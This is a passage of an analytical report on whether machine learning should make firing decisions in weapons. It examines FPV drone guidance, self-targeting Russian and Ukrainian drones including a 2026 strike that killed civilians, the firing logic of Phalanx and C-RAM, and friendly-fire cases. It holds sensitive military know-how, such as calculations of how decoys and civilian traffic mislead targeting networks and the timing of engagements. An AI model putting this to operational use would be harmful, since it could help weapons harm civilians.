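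In 2024 Makarchuk said that Brave1 was already planning for a near future with no connection between pilot and drone on the front line. Radio links have become so unreliable that both armies now buy thousands of kilometres of cable. But both still use pilots, which weakens the argument that jamming must leave the firing decision to the machine. In front-line fighting an army can often keep the pilot connected by buying cable. Where the cable is too heavy or too short, a module costing less than $100 can guide the drone to the target the pilot already chose.

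### Targets that appear after the link has gone

A drone that needs a pilot to mark its target cannot attack something the pilot never saw. If a column of lorries comes out of a wood two minutes after the link fails, the drone must fly past it, return or crash. The same happens when a marked tank drives behind a building and the tracker loses it, even if another tank is in the open nearby.

The published hit rates limit how often ordinary FPV attacks can fail before the pilot marks a target. A successful attack requires a marked target, so the share of launches in which the pilot marks one must be at least as large as the success rate. If the brigade Azhnyuk describes succeeded in 71 per cent of launches, at most 29 per cent failed before the mark. For the Nemesis brigade, the limit is half. Both limits assume that the units counted every launch. If they counted only attacks in which the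 pilot marked a target, the rates don't measure earlier failures.

The same approach can compare the value of steering with the value of deciding. Write b₀ for the hit rate after marking without guidance, and c for the rate at which a drone that chose its own targets would hit a proper one after losing its pilot too early. Then

gain from steering = a × (b − b₀)

gain from deciding = (1 − a) × c

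Suppose that pilots can mark a target in 80 per cent of launches. To match Azhnyuk's rise from 20 to 71 per cent, b₀ must be 25 per cent and b about 89 per cent, so steering adds 51 percentage points. Suppose also that the drone could choose its own target and succeed in half of the other launches, which is generous because software often misses tanks that pilots can see. Letting the drone decide would then add 10 points, about a fifth of what steering adds.

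As a falls, deciding adds more and steering adds less. With the other figures unchanged, the two gains are equal when pilots can mark a target in about 44 per cent of launches. If they can do so in only 20 per cent, steering adds 13 percentage points and deciding adds 40. These results depend on a manufacturer's figures and an invented value for c. They leave out wrongful engagements, which would reduce the value of deciding, and attacks that an army never launches because it knows the link will not reach. But they show how people who argue from different parts of the war can disagree about which use of machine learning matters more and both be right.

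A long flight without a link does not always mean a low value of a, because a planner can mark fixed targets, such as refineries, before take-off. The crew of a Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, receives a 15- to 20-page plan that describes the target and the mission minute by minute, with satellite images and the positions of air defences. CSIS reports that a typical route for such drones has more than 1,000 waypoints. A person has chosen the target more carefully than any FPV pilot can, and jamming during the flight does not change that choice. Confinement therefore has almost no disadvantage in such strikes, as long as the drone can navigate without satellites and nothing important changes at the site during the flight.

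Fixed checks would not safely recover the lost attacks in most places, because the neural network would still choose which vehicle to hit within a permitted area. DroneXL reports that Ukraine keeps people in charge of choosing targets for deep strikes because those drones spend hours over civilian areas.

That leaves moving targets far behind the front, such as supply convoys. A planner may know which road they use and roughly when, but not where a particular lorry will be an hour after launch. Fibre-optic cable cannot reach that far and relays may not, so the pilot may have no picture when the lorry appears. Hornet is used against these targets, and if its crews lose contact before the lorries come into view, they can choose the road and time of the attack but cannot select a particular lorry.

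## Drones that choose their own target after launch

Since 2025, Russia has probably been using drones whose software picks the target in flight, and Ukraine has tested its own. Such drones could attack a target that no pilot has seen, so they are the best test of whether machine learning is most valuable in the firing decision. But few cases are known, and nobody has published a hit rate for any of them.

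### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in the south-eastern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. A New York Times investigation published on 24 August, and summarised by the exiled Russian news site Meduza (2026), relied on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined wreckage.

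The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model made of foam and plywood. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, in the ordinary version an operator marks the target, and the software follows it without identifying what it is.

The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found that the drones contained the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars and can run neural networks.

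Investigators believe that operators programmed each drone to fly to a particular site, in this case the petrol station. The drone could use stored images of the terrain to stay on course. As it got close, its software searched the site for a kind of object it had learned to recognise, such as a propane tank, and chose one to hit.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the approach to its target, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

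### What investigators learned from the wreckage

The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was flying the drone. A pilot who picks a target by video needs the drone to send pictures, and if it sends them by radio, air defence crews can detect the signal. A fibre-optic cable would also explain the silence, but the investigators do not report finding a spool, which would be hard to miss in the wreckage.

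A drone with no pilot could be flying to coordinates that a planner picked. The evidence that this drone's software chose the target comes from its computer's memory, which the Russians had not encrypted. Ukrainian experts said they found the terrain images there, along with code showing which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. "Machines are making decisions to strike," Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, told the New York Times.

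Officials have described more of this evidence than they have shown publicly. They showed reporters the wreckage of two drones of the same kind, each containing an Nvidia module, but Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own, but this does not establish what they were doing. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, and CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) repeat the newspaper's account, so they do not independently confirm it.

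However, the evidence for the Ukrainians' explanation predates the deaths. Three days before the strike, Zakharchenko (2026), in *Kremlin Employing AI-Controlled Attack, Recce Drones Over Zaporizhzhia*, reported that Russia had begun using an autonomous Molniya in large numbers in the region. Ukrainians had already found wreckage with a camera and a computer but no antenna, and they say the Russian trials there began in May. The drone in this strike therefore probably had no pilot and was built to choose its final target. It is much less certain whether it had chosen a target when it hit the wall and, if so, which one.

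### Which interlock would have mattered

The three deaths do not show that the software picked the wrong target, because the drone flew into a building on its way to the petrol station where operators had sent it. It was apparently looking for the kind of object it was meant to attack, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same building.

If the drone had needed an operator's consent over a live link, the operator would have seen a propane tank at a petrol station that the Russians had already decided to attack, and would probably have approved the strike. A pilot might have turned away on seeing people below, but only if the pilot cared about sparing them. A pilot who just steered round the building would have set off the warhead beside propane tanks, perhaps killing more people.

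A fixed check on position would probably have allowed the attack too, because the side that launches the drone also sets the permitted area. A collision monitor like the one that pulls F-16s out of dives might have stopped the drone from hitting the wall, but the drone would then have flown on to the tanks. A rule that kept the warhead unarmed until the drone was very close to its target could have prevented the explosion, provided the wall was outside that distance.

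The most useful interlock would have been a ban on attacking petrol stations in cities, applied by a commander before launch or by an onboard map. The law already protects such a place unless it contributes effectively to military action, and even then the rule of proportionality applies. The Red Cross's proposal to confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians would also have ruled out this attack. But an interlock only enforces the wishes of the people who set it. Confinement protects against a machine doing something its users didn't intend, and apart from the crash, there is little sign that this one did.

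The strike is also weak evidence for letting machine learning make the firing decision, because a propane tank at a petrol station does not move and a planner could have marked it before take-off, as with a refinery. The software may still have corrected a navigation error or saved the planner some work by recognising the tank on arrival.

A drone that flies without a radio may also escape the detectors Ukrainians rely on for early warning, a danger Zakharchenko raises. This advantage does not depend on who chooses the target, because a drone sent to a marked point can also fly without a radio.

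### Russia's V2U

The V2U, a small Russian attack drone, is a better test because it searches for targets whose position may be unknown at launch. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate described it publicly in June 2025. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates the drone's first known combat use to February 2025, in the Sumy region, but says this account depends on the Ukrainian reports being true.

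According to CSIS's study of Russian drones, the V2U carries a warhead of up to three kilograms and has a range of 40 to 60 kilometres, or more than 100 with a petrol engine. It also carries a Jetson Orin, which reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely available neural network that finds and labels objects in a picture. Six or seven V2Us can fly in formation. CSIS infers that they may recognise each other by marks painted on their wings, which would let them coordinate without radio.

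UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals specifications of Russia’s AI-powered V2U strike drone* reports that an operator could take manual control of early V2Us through a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile network. Drones that Ukrainians intercepted in June and July 2025 still had mobile modems. Those from October and November had no modem or other outside link, which is the main reason CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat".

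This timing weakens the most alarming report about the V2U. In May 2025, according to CSIS, seven of the drones left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS interprets this as the drones choosing their target as a group. But V2Us captured in the following weeks had modems, so an operator may have ordered the attack. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, adds that V2Us attacked people at markets. Software generated the entry, so this claim needs confirmation before it can be used as evidence.

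Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the Zaporizhzhia strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians. If software chose the targets in the V2U attacks, the Zaporizhzhia strike was not the first such attack on civilians, but it may still be the first with documented deaths.

Outside observers would also struggle to tell whether a V2U that attacked a crowd had made a mistake. Its makers may have trained it to attack people, or it may have mistaken civilian cars for military ones. CSIS does not make clear how well the network distinguishes between objects. YOLOv5 normally assigns each object to a category, but CSIS describes the V2U as recognising vehicles and human activity by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification", which could leave it unable to tell a civilian car from a military vehicle.

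By leaving out the modem, Russia's engineers gave up the chance to correct the drone in flight or watch its video, which is some evidence that they value a drone that decides for itself. But the modem relied on the enemy's phone network and may have worked too rarely to be worth including, in which case they gave up little. Russia also kept using drones with human-chosen targets on a large scale, including about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025 alone, according to CSIS. CSIS gives no launch count, hit rate or error rate for the V2U.

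There is even less evidence for reports of other Russian drones that pick their own targets. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* takes its account of the Shahed MS001 from a Ukrainian major general. That drone has a radio modem, so it could have an operator. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes the newer Geran-4 as detecting and striking targets on its own, but gives no results.

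### Ukraine's "Terminator mode" and the Crimea tests

A Ukrainian test may have killed people this way well before the V2U appeared in combat. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) records New Scientist's report of 10 June 2026, in which Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker and senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry, described a test held two years earlier.

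In the test, ten quadcopters flew towards the front line, switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", and attacked whatever they found in a set area. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all," and reports that his company has not repeated the trial.

Accounts of the test differ on its location and result. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) places it near Bakhmut and says it killed two Russian soldiers. Two months later, in the same journal, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) placed it near Chasiv Yar and gave no number of dead. The locations may differ only through loose wording, since Chasiv Yar is just west of Bakhmut. The result is harder to settle. Kokhanovskyy claimed in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian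 soldiers* that "we know everything will be dead". If two soldiers died, at least eight of the ten drones killed nobody, unless several hit the same soldier.

The drones sent back no video, so any count of the dead must have come from elsewhere, such as a reconnaissance drone. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Its rules prohibit AI from controlling the final stage of an attack, so officials have a reason to stay silent even if Kokhanovskyy is right. He also has an interest in the story, because he wants those rules changed and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step. *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, a newsletter article, qualifies the claim with "if accurate".

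Even if every detail is correct, the test shows little about how well software distinguishes targets. The drones were set to attack everything, and the main safeguard was choosing an area that held only enemy soldiers. That safeguard fails if a civilian walks in, and even among soldiers the law protects the wounded, medics and anyone surrendering. A network that can detect a person may not recognise any of these protected people.

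Ukraine has since run more tests, striking occupied Crimea with the drone that Mykhailo Fedorov described in a July 2026 interview. He said it chooses its targets with no radio link to a pilot. Fedorov is a stronger source than a manufacturer because he had just been in charge of the defence ministry, but he gave no success rate. Meduza noted in August that nobody had reported any deaths from these attacks.

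In the same interview, Fedorov called systems that attack independently the next stage of military development, according to NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*. He expected this stage to lead eventually to battles between AI-controlled drones.

Some Ukrainian drones already at the front may be able to choose their own targets after launch. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that soldiers of the Khartiia brigade have described using the Bumblebee, a drone from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. Its software helps it pick out a particular target from a database, lock on and strike, and it can work with or without a pilot. As with Hornet, another drone from a Schmidt company, it is unclear from that description whether a person approves the target when no pilot is flying.

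### Decoys and civilian vehicles

A drone that searches for its own target will meet many objects it should leave alone, and even a small error rate can then produce a large share of bad attacks. Suppose an area holds m proper targets and d other objects. The network accepts a proper target with probability r and wrongly accepts one of the others with probability f. If the drone is equally likely to come across any of them and attacks the first one the network accepts, the share of its attacks that fall on proper targets is

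m × r / (m × r + d × f)

If a field contains 10 real tanks and 30 inflatable ones, and a network accepts 90 per cent of the real tanks and 30 per cent of the decoys as targets, half of its attacks will hit decoys. If the enemy makes better decoys and the network accepts 60 per cent of them, that share rises to two-thirds.

Civilian traffic has the same effect. In a hypothetical example, a road carries two military lorries for every 98 civilian vehicles, and a network accepts 90 per cent of the military lorries as targets but only 2 per cent of the civilian vehicles. It would still direct just over half of its attacks at civilian vehicles. A good score in a trial with equal numbers of tanks and cars can therefore be misleading.

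The size of f depends on the target. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* describes it as quite feasible for a drone to recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers, because they look so different from anything else it is likely to see. But both armies move many of their soldiers in civilian vehicles such as vans. A drone could hardly tell a van carrying soldiers from any other van unless it saw people in uniform getting in. If it attacks vans at all, f may be almost as high as r.

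Decoys fool human pilots too, but they may be a bigger problem for drones that choose targets with machine learning. Every copy of the network has the same weakness, so a decoy that fools one drone will probably fool the next until engineers retrain the software, whereas pilots can warn each other the same day. A drone with no link also sends back no pictures of what it hit, so its own side may not find out that it has been attacking decoys.

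All of this is inferred from how such networks work. No published count shows how many drones that chose their own targets have hit decoys, or whether pilots in the same area would have done better.

### No comparison with drones that a person aims

People who want learned software to make the firing decision need evidence that it gives an army an advantage over software that only steers towards a target a human has chosen. The best evidence would come from flying the same drone in the same sector, with a person marking the target on some flights and the software choosing it on others, then counting hits on valid targets, wrongful attacks and flights that found no target. Neither army has published such a comparison. The table shows how little evidence the known cases provide.

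| Case | Drones launched | Reported result | Link to an operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2U, from February 2025 | No figure | Attacks, but no hit rate | Modem at first, none by October 2025 |
| Ukrainian test, about mid-2024 | 10 | Two soldiers killed, in one account | None |
| Ukrainian tests in Crimea | No figure | No reported deaths | No radio link, according to Fedorov |
| Molniya strike, 6 July 2026 | About six in one group | One hit a wall and killed three civilians | None |

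There is no hit rate even for the Zaporizhzhia group. Some of the AI-equipped drones in the attack exploded and others failed to go off, but there is no public account of what each had chosen to attack. The estimate that a drone left to itself would succeed in half of the flights that lose contact early is therefore still made up. The true figure might be a tenth of that, or it might be more than half.

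There are enough drone flights to make the comparison. An army would need about 93 flights of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between hit rates of 30 and 50 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting the difference between wrongful attack rates of 1 and 2 per cent would take about 2,300 flights of each kind, roughly the number of Molniya-2 launches in a month. Ukraine makes about 500,000 small FPV drones a month, according to a Pentagon official quoted by NV.

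*Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* points out that drones with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it hard to check an attack afterwards or decide who was responsible. To find out what happened, an army would have to recover the drone's computer or send a second drone to watch.

A fair comparison would also have to compare attacks made under similar conditions. Commanders will tend to send self-targeting drones where pilots cannot keep a link, so a lower hit rate there could still be a gain if the alternative was no attack. Crediting the software with every hit at places such as petrol stations would overstate its value, because a person could have marked the target before launch. Russia and Ukraine may have made such comparisons in secret, since both have kept working on these drones.

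## Missile and rocket defence when only seconds remain

Jamming rarely cuts a ship's crew off from its short-range defensive guns, but the crew may have only seconds to act. According to Kunstmann's *Close-in Weapons Systems* (2025), the US Navy has these guns to respond automatically, faster than any person can react. Phalanx, the most widely used of them, has been able to fire without a person approving each target since 1980, long before navies had useful neural networks. So even here, where the case for letting learned software decide when to fire should be strongest, a gun can fire automatically without it.

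### How many seconds there are

Phalanx, a six-barrelled gun with its own search and tracking radars, is a ship's last defence against missiles. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval guns, gives its effective range as 1,490 metres. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, apparently part of a US Navy training manual, gives the speed of slower anti-ship missiles as Mach 0.9 (about 300 metres per second) and that of faster ones as Mach 2 (about 680 metres per second) or more.

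Each time in the table is distance divided by speed. The speeds of the mortar round, grenade and drones are approximate figures for typical weapons, and the grenade is assumed to be fired from 100 metres away.

| Threat | Speed | Distance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower anti-ship missile | 300 m/s | 1,490 m | 5.0 s |
| Faster anti-ship missile | 680 m/s | 1,490 m | 2.2 s |
| Mortar round | 200 m/s | 2,000 m | 10 s |
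| Rocket-propelled grenade | 300 m/s | 100 m | 0.3 s |
| Propeller-driven attack drone | 50 m/s | 1,490 m | 30 s |
| Small quadcopter | 15 m/s | 1,490 m | 99 s |

Phalanx cannot use all of its five seconds. Its bullets leave the barrel at 1,113 metres per second, so they need at least 1.3 seconds to reach the edge of the gun's effective range at 1,490 metres, while the missile keeps approaching. To hit the slower missile at that range, the gun must fire when the missile is about 1.9 kilometres away, or 2.4 kilometres for the faster one. Late hits are also dangerous because the wreckage keeps flying towards the ship. In 1983 the frigate USS Antrim shot down a practice drone at close range, and the debris bounced off the sea, set the ship on fire and killed a civilian instructor.

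The decision to fire therefore has to come earlier, when there is somewhat more time. According to NavWeaps, the 1988 version of Phalanx ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 metres and engages at 3,600. The slower missile takes 18 seconds to fly from one range to the other, and the faster one takes eight. The ship's other sensors may have detected a missile sooner. By the rule of thumb for radio over flat ground, a radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at a height of four metres when it is about 27 kilometres away. That gives 89 seconds' warning of the slower missile and 39 of the faster one. The training manual allows less than a minute between detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it.

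Pressing a button when a light comes on takes a person about a quarter of a second, but judgment takes longer. American road engineers allow a driver 2.5 seconds to notice a hazard and start braking, and a radar operator has a harder job, because the dot on the screen could be an airliner or a friendly jet. An alert crew could probably approve fire at one slow missile in 18 seconds. Eight seconds would be very tight, especially if a second missile followed close behind. When Phalanx shot down a Houthi missile for the first time, in January 2024, the missile had come within a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely. At 300 metres per second, it was little more than five seconds from impact.

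The land version, C-RAM, protects bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. It went to Iraq in 2005. Its explosive shells are effective against mortar rounds at up to 2,000 metres and take 3.69 seconds to fly that far, according to NavWeaps. If we ignore air resistance, a mortar round fired at 45 degrees towards a target D metres away stays in the air for

√(2D/g) seconds

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. From four kilometres, that is about 29 seconds. To catch the round at full range, the gun must open fire about 14 seconds before impact, because the round needs ten seconds for its last two kilometres and the shells need almost four to reach it. If the radar takes five seconds to work out the round's path, about ten are left for a decision. A mortar round from far away thus gives people more time than a fast missile does, though one from nearby gives them much less.

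Vehicles have the least time to respond. A vehicle protection system detects an incoming grenade or missile by radar and destroys it a few metres away with a small charge. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) uses Arena, a Russian system on the T-80 tank, as its example. A grenade fired from 100 metres arrives in a third of a second, and one fired from 50 metres arrives before a person could press a button. Nobody can approve each shot, so the crew's only choice is whether to switch the system on. According to published descriptions, Arena responds only to objects approaching at roughly 70 to 700 metres per second on a course that would hit the vehicle. This rule identifies incoming grenades well but does not protect soldiers walking beside the tank, who are in danger whenever a charge goes off.

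### How Phalanx decides to fire

Phalanx's search radar measures each object's direction, distance, speed, heading and height. The gun's computer then discards anything moving away. If an object is not heading straight for the ship, the computer works out from its speed and heading whether it could still turn and hit. The computer also discards objects whose speed falls outside a range, which the operator can adjust within set bounds.

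If an object passes these tests, the gun turns towards it and the more precise tracking radar takes over at about eight kilometres. If the crew has chosen automatic mode, the gun fires by itself, checks whether it has destroyed the target and stops. In manual mode, it displays a recommendation to fire and an operator pulls the trigger. The operator can also break off an automatic engagement, but this offers little protection when so few seconds are available.

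Phalanx fires at objects that move like a missile attacking the ship, without identifying them. It does not use "identification friend or foe" (IFF), the radio system in which a ship sends a coded signal and friendly aircraft reply automatically.

Phalanx's two interlocks are a fixed check on the radar track and a person's decision to switch on automatic mode. By switching it on, the crew consents in advance to fire at anything that passes the check while the mode stays on. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2013), Lord Astor of Hever, then a British defence minister, said that an automatic weapon of this kind reacts to a few stimuli in the same way each time, as an automatic gearbox does. He contrasted this with systems that rely on AI, whose results might not be fully predictable in detail.

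Engineers later extended the idea to a whole ship. Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001) describe a June 1993 test aboard the USS Whidbey Island of a system that combined readings from several radars and other sensors into one picture and connected it to both Phalanx and a short-range missile launcher. They call it a "doctrine-controlled combat system", where doctrine means rules that the crew sets beforehand. The Navy's later version can recommend an engagement to its operators or, in automatic mode, fire the weapons and launch decoys without operator action.

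Machine-speed firing is therefore decades older than machine learning in weapons, and it does not by itself require machine learning in the firing decision. Emil Michael's example of a hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond is a weak argument for including it, since Phalanx's rules work in a fraction of that time. The decoys that may accompany a warhead give Michael a better argument, because they can match its speed and course and so pass a check based on those alone. Even then, a network could rank the objects while a fixed check confirmed that the chosen one was heading for the defended area. If the network chose a decoy, the defender would waste an interceptor and might let the warhead through, but would not shoot down an airliner.

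The rules work well partly because, where the gun is, an object's path is close to proof that it is a threat, which is never true of a lorry on a road. Few harmless things fly straight at a warship at 300 metres per second, and a mortar round follows a curve that no aircraft would fly. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* explains that C-RAM's fire control predicts the round's path, ranks the targets, sounds an alarm for exposed soldiers and directs the gun.

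This may be why such guns worried so few people. The Dutch peace organisation PAX notes in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that Phalanx and its Dutch counterpart, Goalkeeper, raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns. American policy also treats weapons that defend ships and bases more leniently than other autonomous weapons. Bode and Watts, in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), think this tolerance is a mistake. They catalogued automated features in 28 air-defence systems and found that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision, with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". Their objection applies to fixed rules as much as to neural networks, because operators may be unable to judge what the weapon is doing even when a rule perfectly confines its learned component.

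### Small, slow drones

A propeller-driven attack drone needs half a minute to cross Phalanx's effective range, and a small quadcopter needs more than a minute and a half, so a crew has time to look at the target and decide whether to fire. A fixed minimum-speed check works much less well for drones, because light aircraft, helicopters, large birds and the defender's own drones fly at similar speeds. A minimum low enough to include attacking drones also includes these.

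In the 1990s, the US Navy began to worry about small boats and slow aircraft near the shore. Block 1B of its Phalanx gun system added an infrared camera and let an operator identify such targets on a screen. For these slower targets, which were harder to tell apart, the designers gave more of the decision to a person.

That answer fails if hundreds of drones arrive at once, as in the night attack that Michael imagines, because one person cannot check them all. But the gun could not keep up either. At 75 rounds a second, a burst of 100 rounds takes 1.3 seconds, and the barrels then have to swing to the next target. A full magazine of 1,550 rounds is enough for about 15 bursts, and reloading takes up to five minutes. At one burst each, stopping 300 drones would take about 20 magazines. DSIAC's *Up Close and Personal* (2018) quotes an expert who complained that close-in weapons in general often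 run out of ammunition and hoped that lasers would solve the problem. For a base with only a few guns, faster permission to fire would save few lives unless the guns could also shoot more.

A crew can also approve a group of targets at once by switching on automatic mode for one direction and a range of heights, and leaving it on until the attack is over. Armies have used this method against missiles for decades. It works if the defender can keep its own aircraft and drones out of that part of the sky, which is easier for a ship at sea than for a Ukrainian town where friendly drones take off all night.

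Learned recognition could help most in that crowded sky, without making the firing decision. Suppose the gun fires only if an object passes the fixed check and a camera network does not recognise it as a bird, an airliner or a friendly drone. The network could then only block shots. But if it mistook one attacking drone in 50 for a bird, six attackers out of 300 would get through for that reason, so a commander might switch the network off when nothing friendly was flying.

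It is hard to establish how much learned software these guns already use. Published accounts explain Phalanx's firing decision by radar tracks and set limits, and do not mention neural networks. DSIAC reports that Raytheon, the manufacturer, had improved the gun's radar signal processing, but that the company's representative could not give details. Raytheon's SeaRAM, which replaces Phalanx's gun with an 11-missile launcher, gains time without changing who decides. A Raytheon official said that the extra layer of defence gives ships "a little bit more time". SeaRAM can engage a missile farther out, and if it misses, a Phalanx gun can still fire.

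### Interceptor drones

The evidence of new guidance software is clearer for interceptor drones, the small aircraft that Ukraine flies into attacking drones. *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works*, an article by the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET, describes how a crew uses the LITAVR, an interceptor made by F-Drones. The guidance system highlights a target, usually from up to two kilometres. The operator looks at the target, confirms it and presses a button marked "Intercept", and the drone then steers itself. The operator can still control the drone's thrust and detonate its warhead.

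The article compares this to terminal guidance on ordinary FPV drones, which has the same interlock. The operator must consent before the software takes over. There is usually enough time for this. The LITAVR flies at up to 300 kilometres an hour, so if it chases a drone flying at 180, it closes the gap at 33 metres per second and needs a minute to close two kilometres. If the two meet head-on, closing the same distance takes about 15 seconds, which is still more time than a ship's crew gets with a fast missile. The operator has less time against jet-powered attack drones.

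Terminal guidance spread quickly in 2026. F-Drones has fitted it to every LITAVR made since March without raising the price of 83,000 hryvnias, or a little under $2,000. Brave1 says dozens of companies are working on it, and automatic target detection for interceptors is among the armed forces' priorities for the year. Many manufacturers see terminal guidance as a step towards full autonomy.

A learned engagement decision may do the least harm in interceptors. The target usually has no one aboard, a night sky has less clutter than a road, and a mistaken hit on another drone costs only money. The serious risks are hitting a helicopter or aircraft with people in it, and dropping wreckage on a town. A fixed check could reduce the first risk by limiting the height, area and speed at which the interceptor may attack, especially where air traffic control has closed the airspace. Ordinary pilots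 already have time to press the button, so the main reason to remove them would be a shortage of pilots.

### Warships that did not fire

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The United States was neutral in the Iran-Iraq War, and the crew did not expect an attack. Phalanx was in standby mode and could not fire, and the decoy launchers were not armed. The Navy's investigation found that the crew had used neither weapons nor countermeasures to defend the ship, and blamed the ship's officers.

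The interlock that stopped the Stark's Phalanx from firing was its mode switch, which a person had to move out of standby. The computer never got as far as applying its fixed checks, and a neural network in the same gun would have been in standby too. Even in automatic mode, the gun might not have saved the ship. The Stark had only one Phalanx, mounted towards the stern, and the ship's superstructure may have blocked its view of missiles coming from ahead.

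INS Hanit, an Israeli corvette, suffered a similar failure off Beirut on 14 July 2006, when a missile fired by Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, killed four of the crew. The ship carried Phalanx and Barak, an Israeli short-range defensive missile. Israel's military investigation concluded that the crew had received no intelligence suggesting Hezbollah had such a weapon, and that a chain of human errors had left some of the ship's radar and defensive systems out of action. As on the Stark, people had not switched on a defence that could have fired by itself.

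Captains have a reason to leave a gun's automatic mode off when friendly jets are nearby if the gun cannot tell a jet from a missile. Poor recognition can therefore leave real missiles unengaged, because crews are afraid to use the gun. This is a better argument for machine learning in point defence than reaction time is. Crews might keep the gun on if a network could reliably veto shots at friendly and civilian aircraft, and the network would not need the power to start an attack.

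Breakdowns probably stop more of these guns from firing than caution does. According to US Navy records for 1997 to 1999, cited by NavWeaps, Phalanx was available only 72 to 81 per cent of the time, so on average 19 to 28 per cent of the guns could not have fired, whatever the rules allowed.

### Weapons that fired at the wrong target

Phalanx has caused several accidents in exercises, in war and during maintenance. The table lists four. In the second, the gun fired at chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that a ship releases to confuse an incoming missile's radar.

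| Ship | What happened | Interlocks |
|---|---|---|
| USS El Paso, 1989 | Gun hit a practice drone, fired again as it fell and struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer | Fixed check present and passed, but no rule prevented fire towards another ship |
| USS Jarrett, 1991 | Gun fired at chaff from the battleship USS Missouri, and four rounds hit the battleship | Crew had chosen automatic mode, and the chaff passed the fixed check |
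| USS Lake Erie, 1994 | Two rounds left the gun during a test in harbour, apparently hurting nobody | Crew bypassed required inspections for live rounds |
| JDS Yūgiri, 1996 | Japanese crew shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both airmen ejected | Operator consent present, but an officer ordered fire too early |

The first two are failures of fixed checks, which computed their rules correctly, but the rules did not suit the situation. Another simple rule might have helped: the gun must not fire within a few degrees of a friendly ship. A computer can track the positions of other ships in the group, and the gun would give up a small part of its field of fire. A neural network that recognised the falling drone as wreckage could also have helped, but the designers would have had to think of falling wreckage and train the network on examples.

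#### Patriot in 2003

Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles at much longer range, destroyed two friendly jets during the invasion of Iraq. On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British Ministry of Defence inquiry, published the following year, found that Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The computer used rules about the target's track that its designers had made very broad to cover many such missiles. The jet did not answer the battery's IFF query, probably because of a fault on board. The Patriot crew had about a minute, believed that a missile was coming at them and fired.

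There was both a fixed check and operator consent, but neither helped. The crew's approval added little because the screen showed only the computer's own classification, which the crew had been trained to trust.

On 2 April a Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. Specialists who studied the case say the crews accidentally defeated their own safeguard. After the Tornado shootdown, crews kept their launchers on standby as a precaution but left the system's firing mode on automatic. When an officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without meaning to order a shot, the system fired because readying the launchers in that mode counted as consent to fire.

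The Pentagon's Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, pointed out in 2005 that such a weapon rarely meets an enemy. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles. Patriot also shot down two friendly jets, an error rate of about one in 20,000 sorties. To be 95 per cent confident of a rate that low, testers would need some 60,000 trials without a mistake. Hand-written rules have this problem as much as neural networks do, because programmers cannot foresee every track that a friendly aircraft might fly. The army later gave Patriot's operators a larger part in the decision to fire.

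#### Flight PS752

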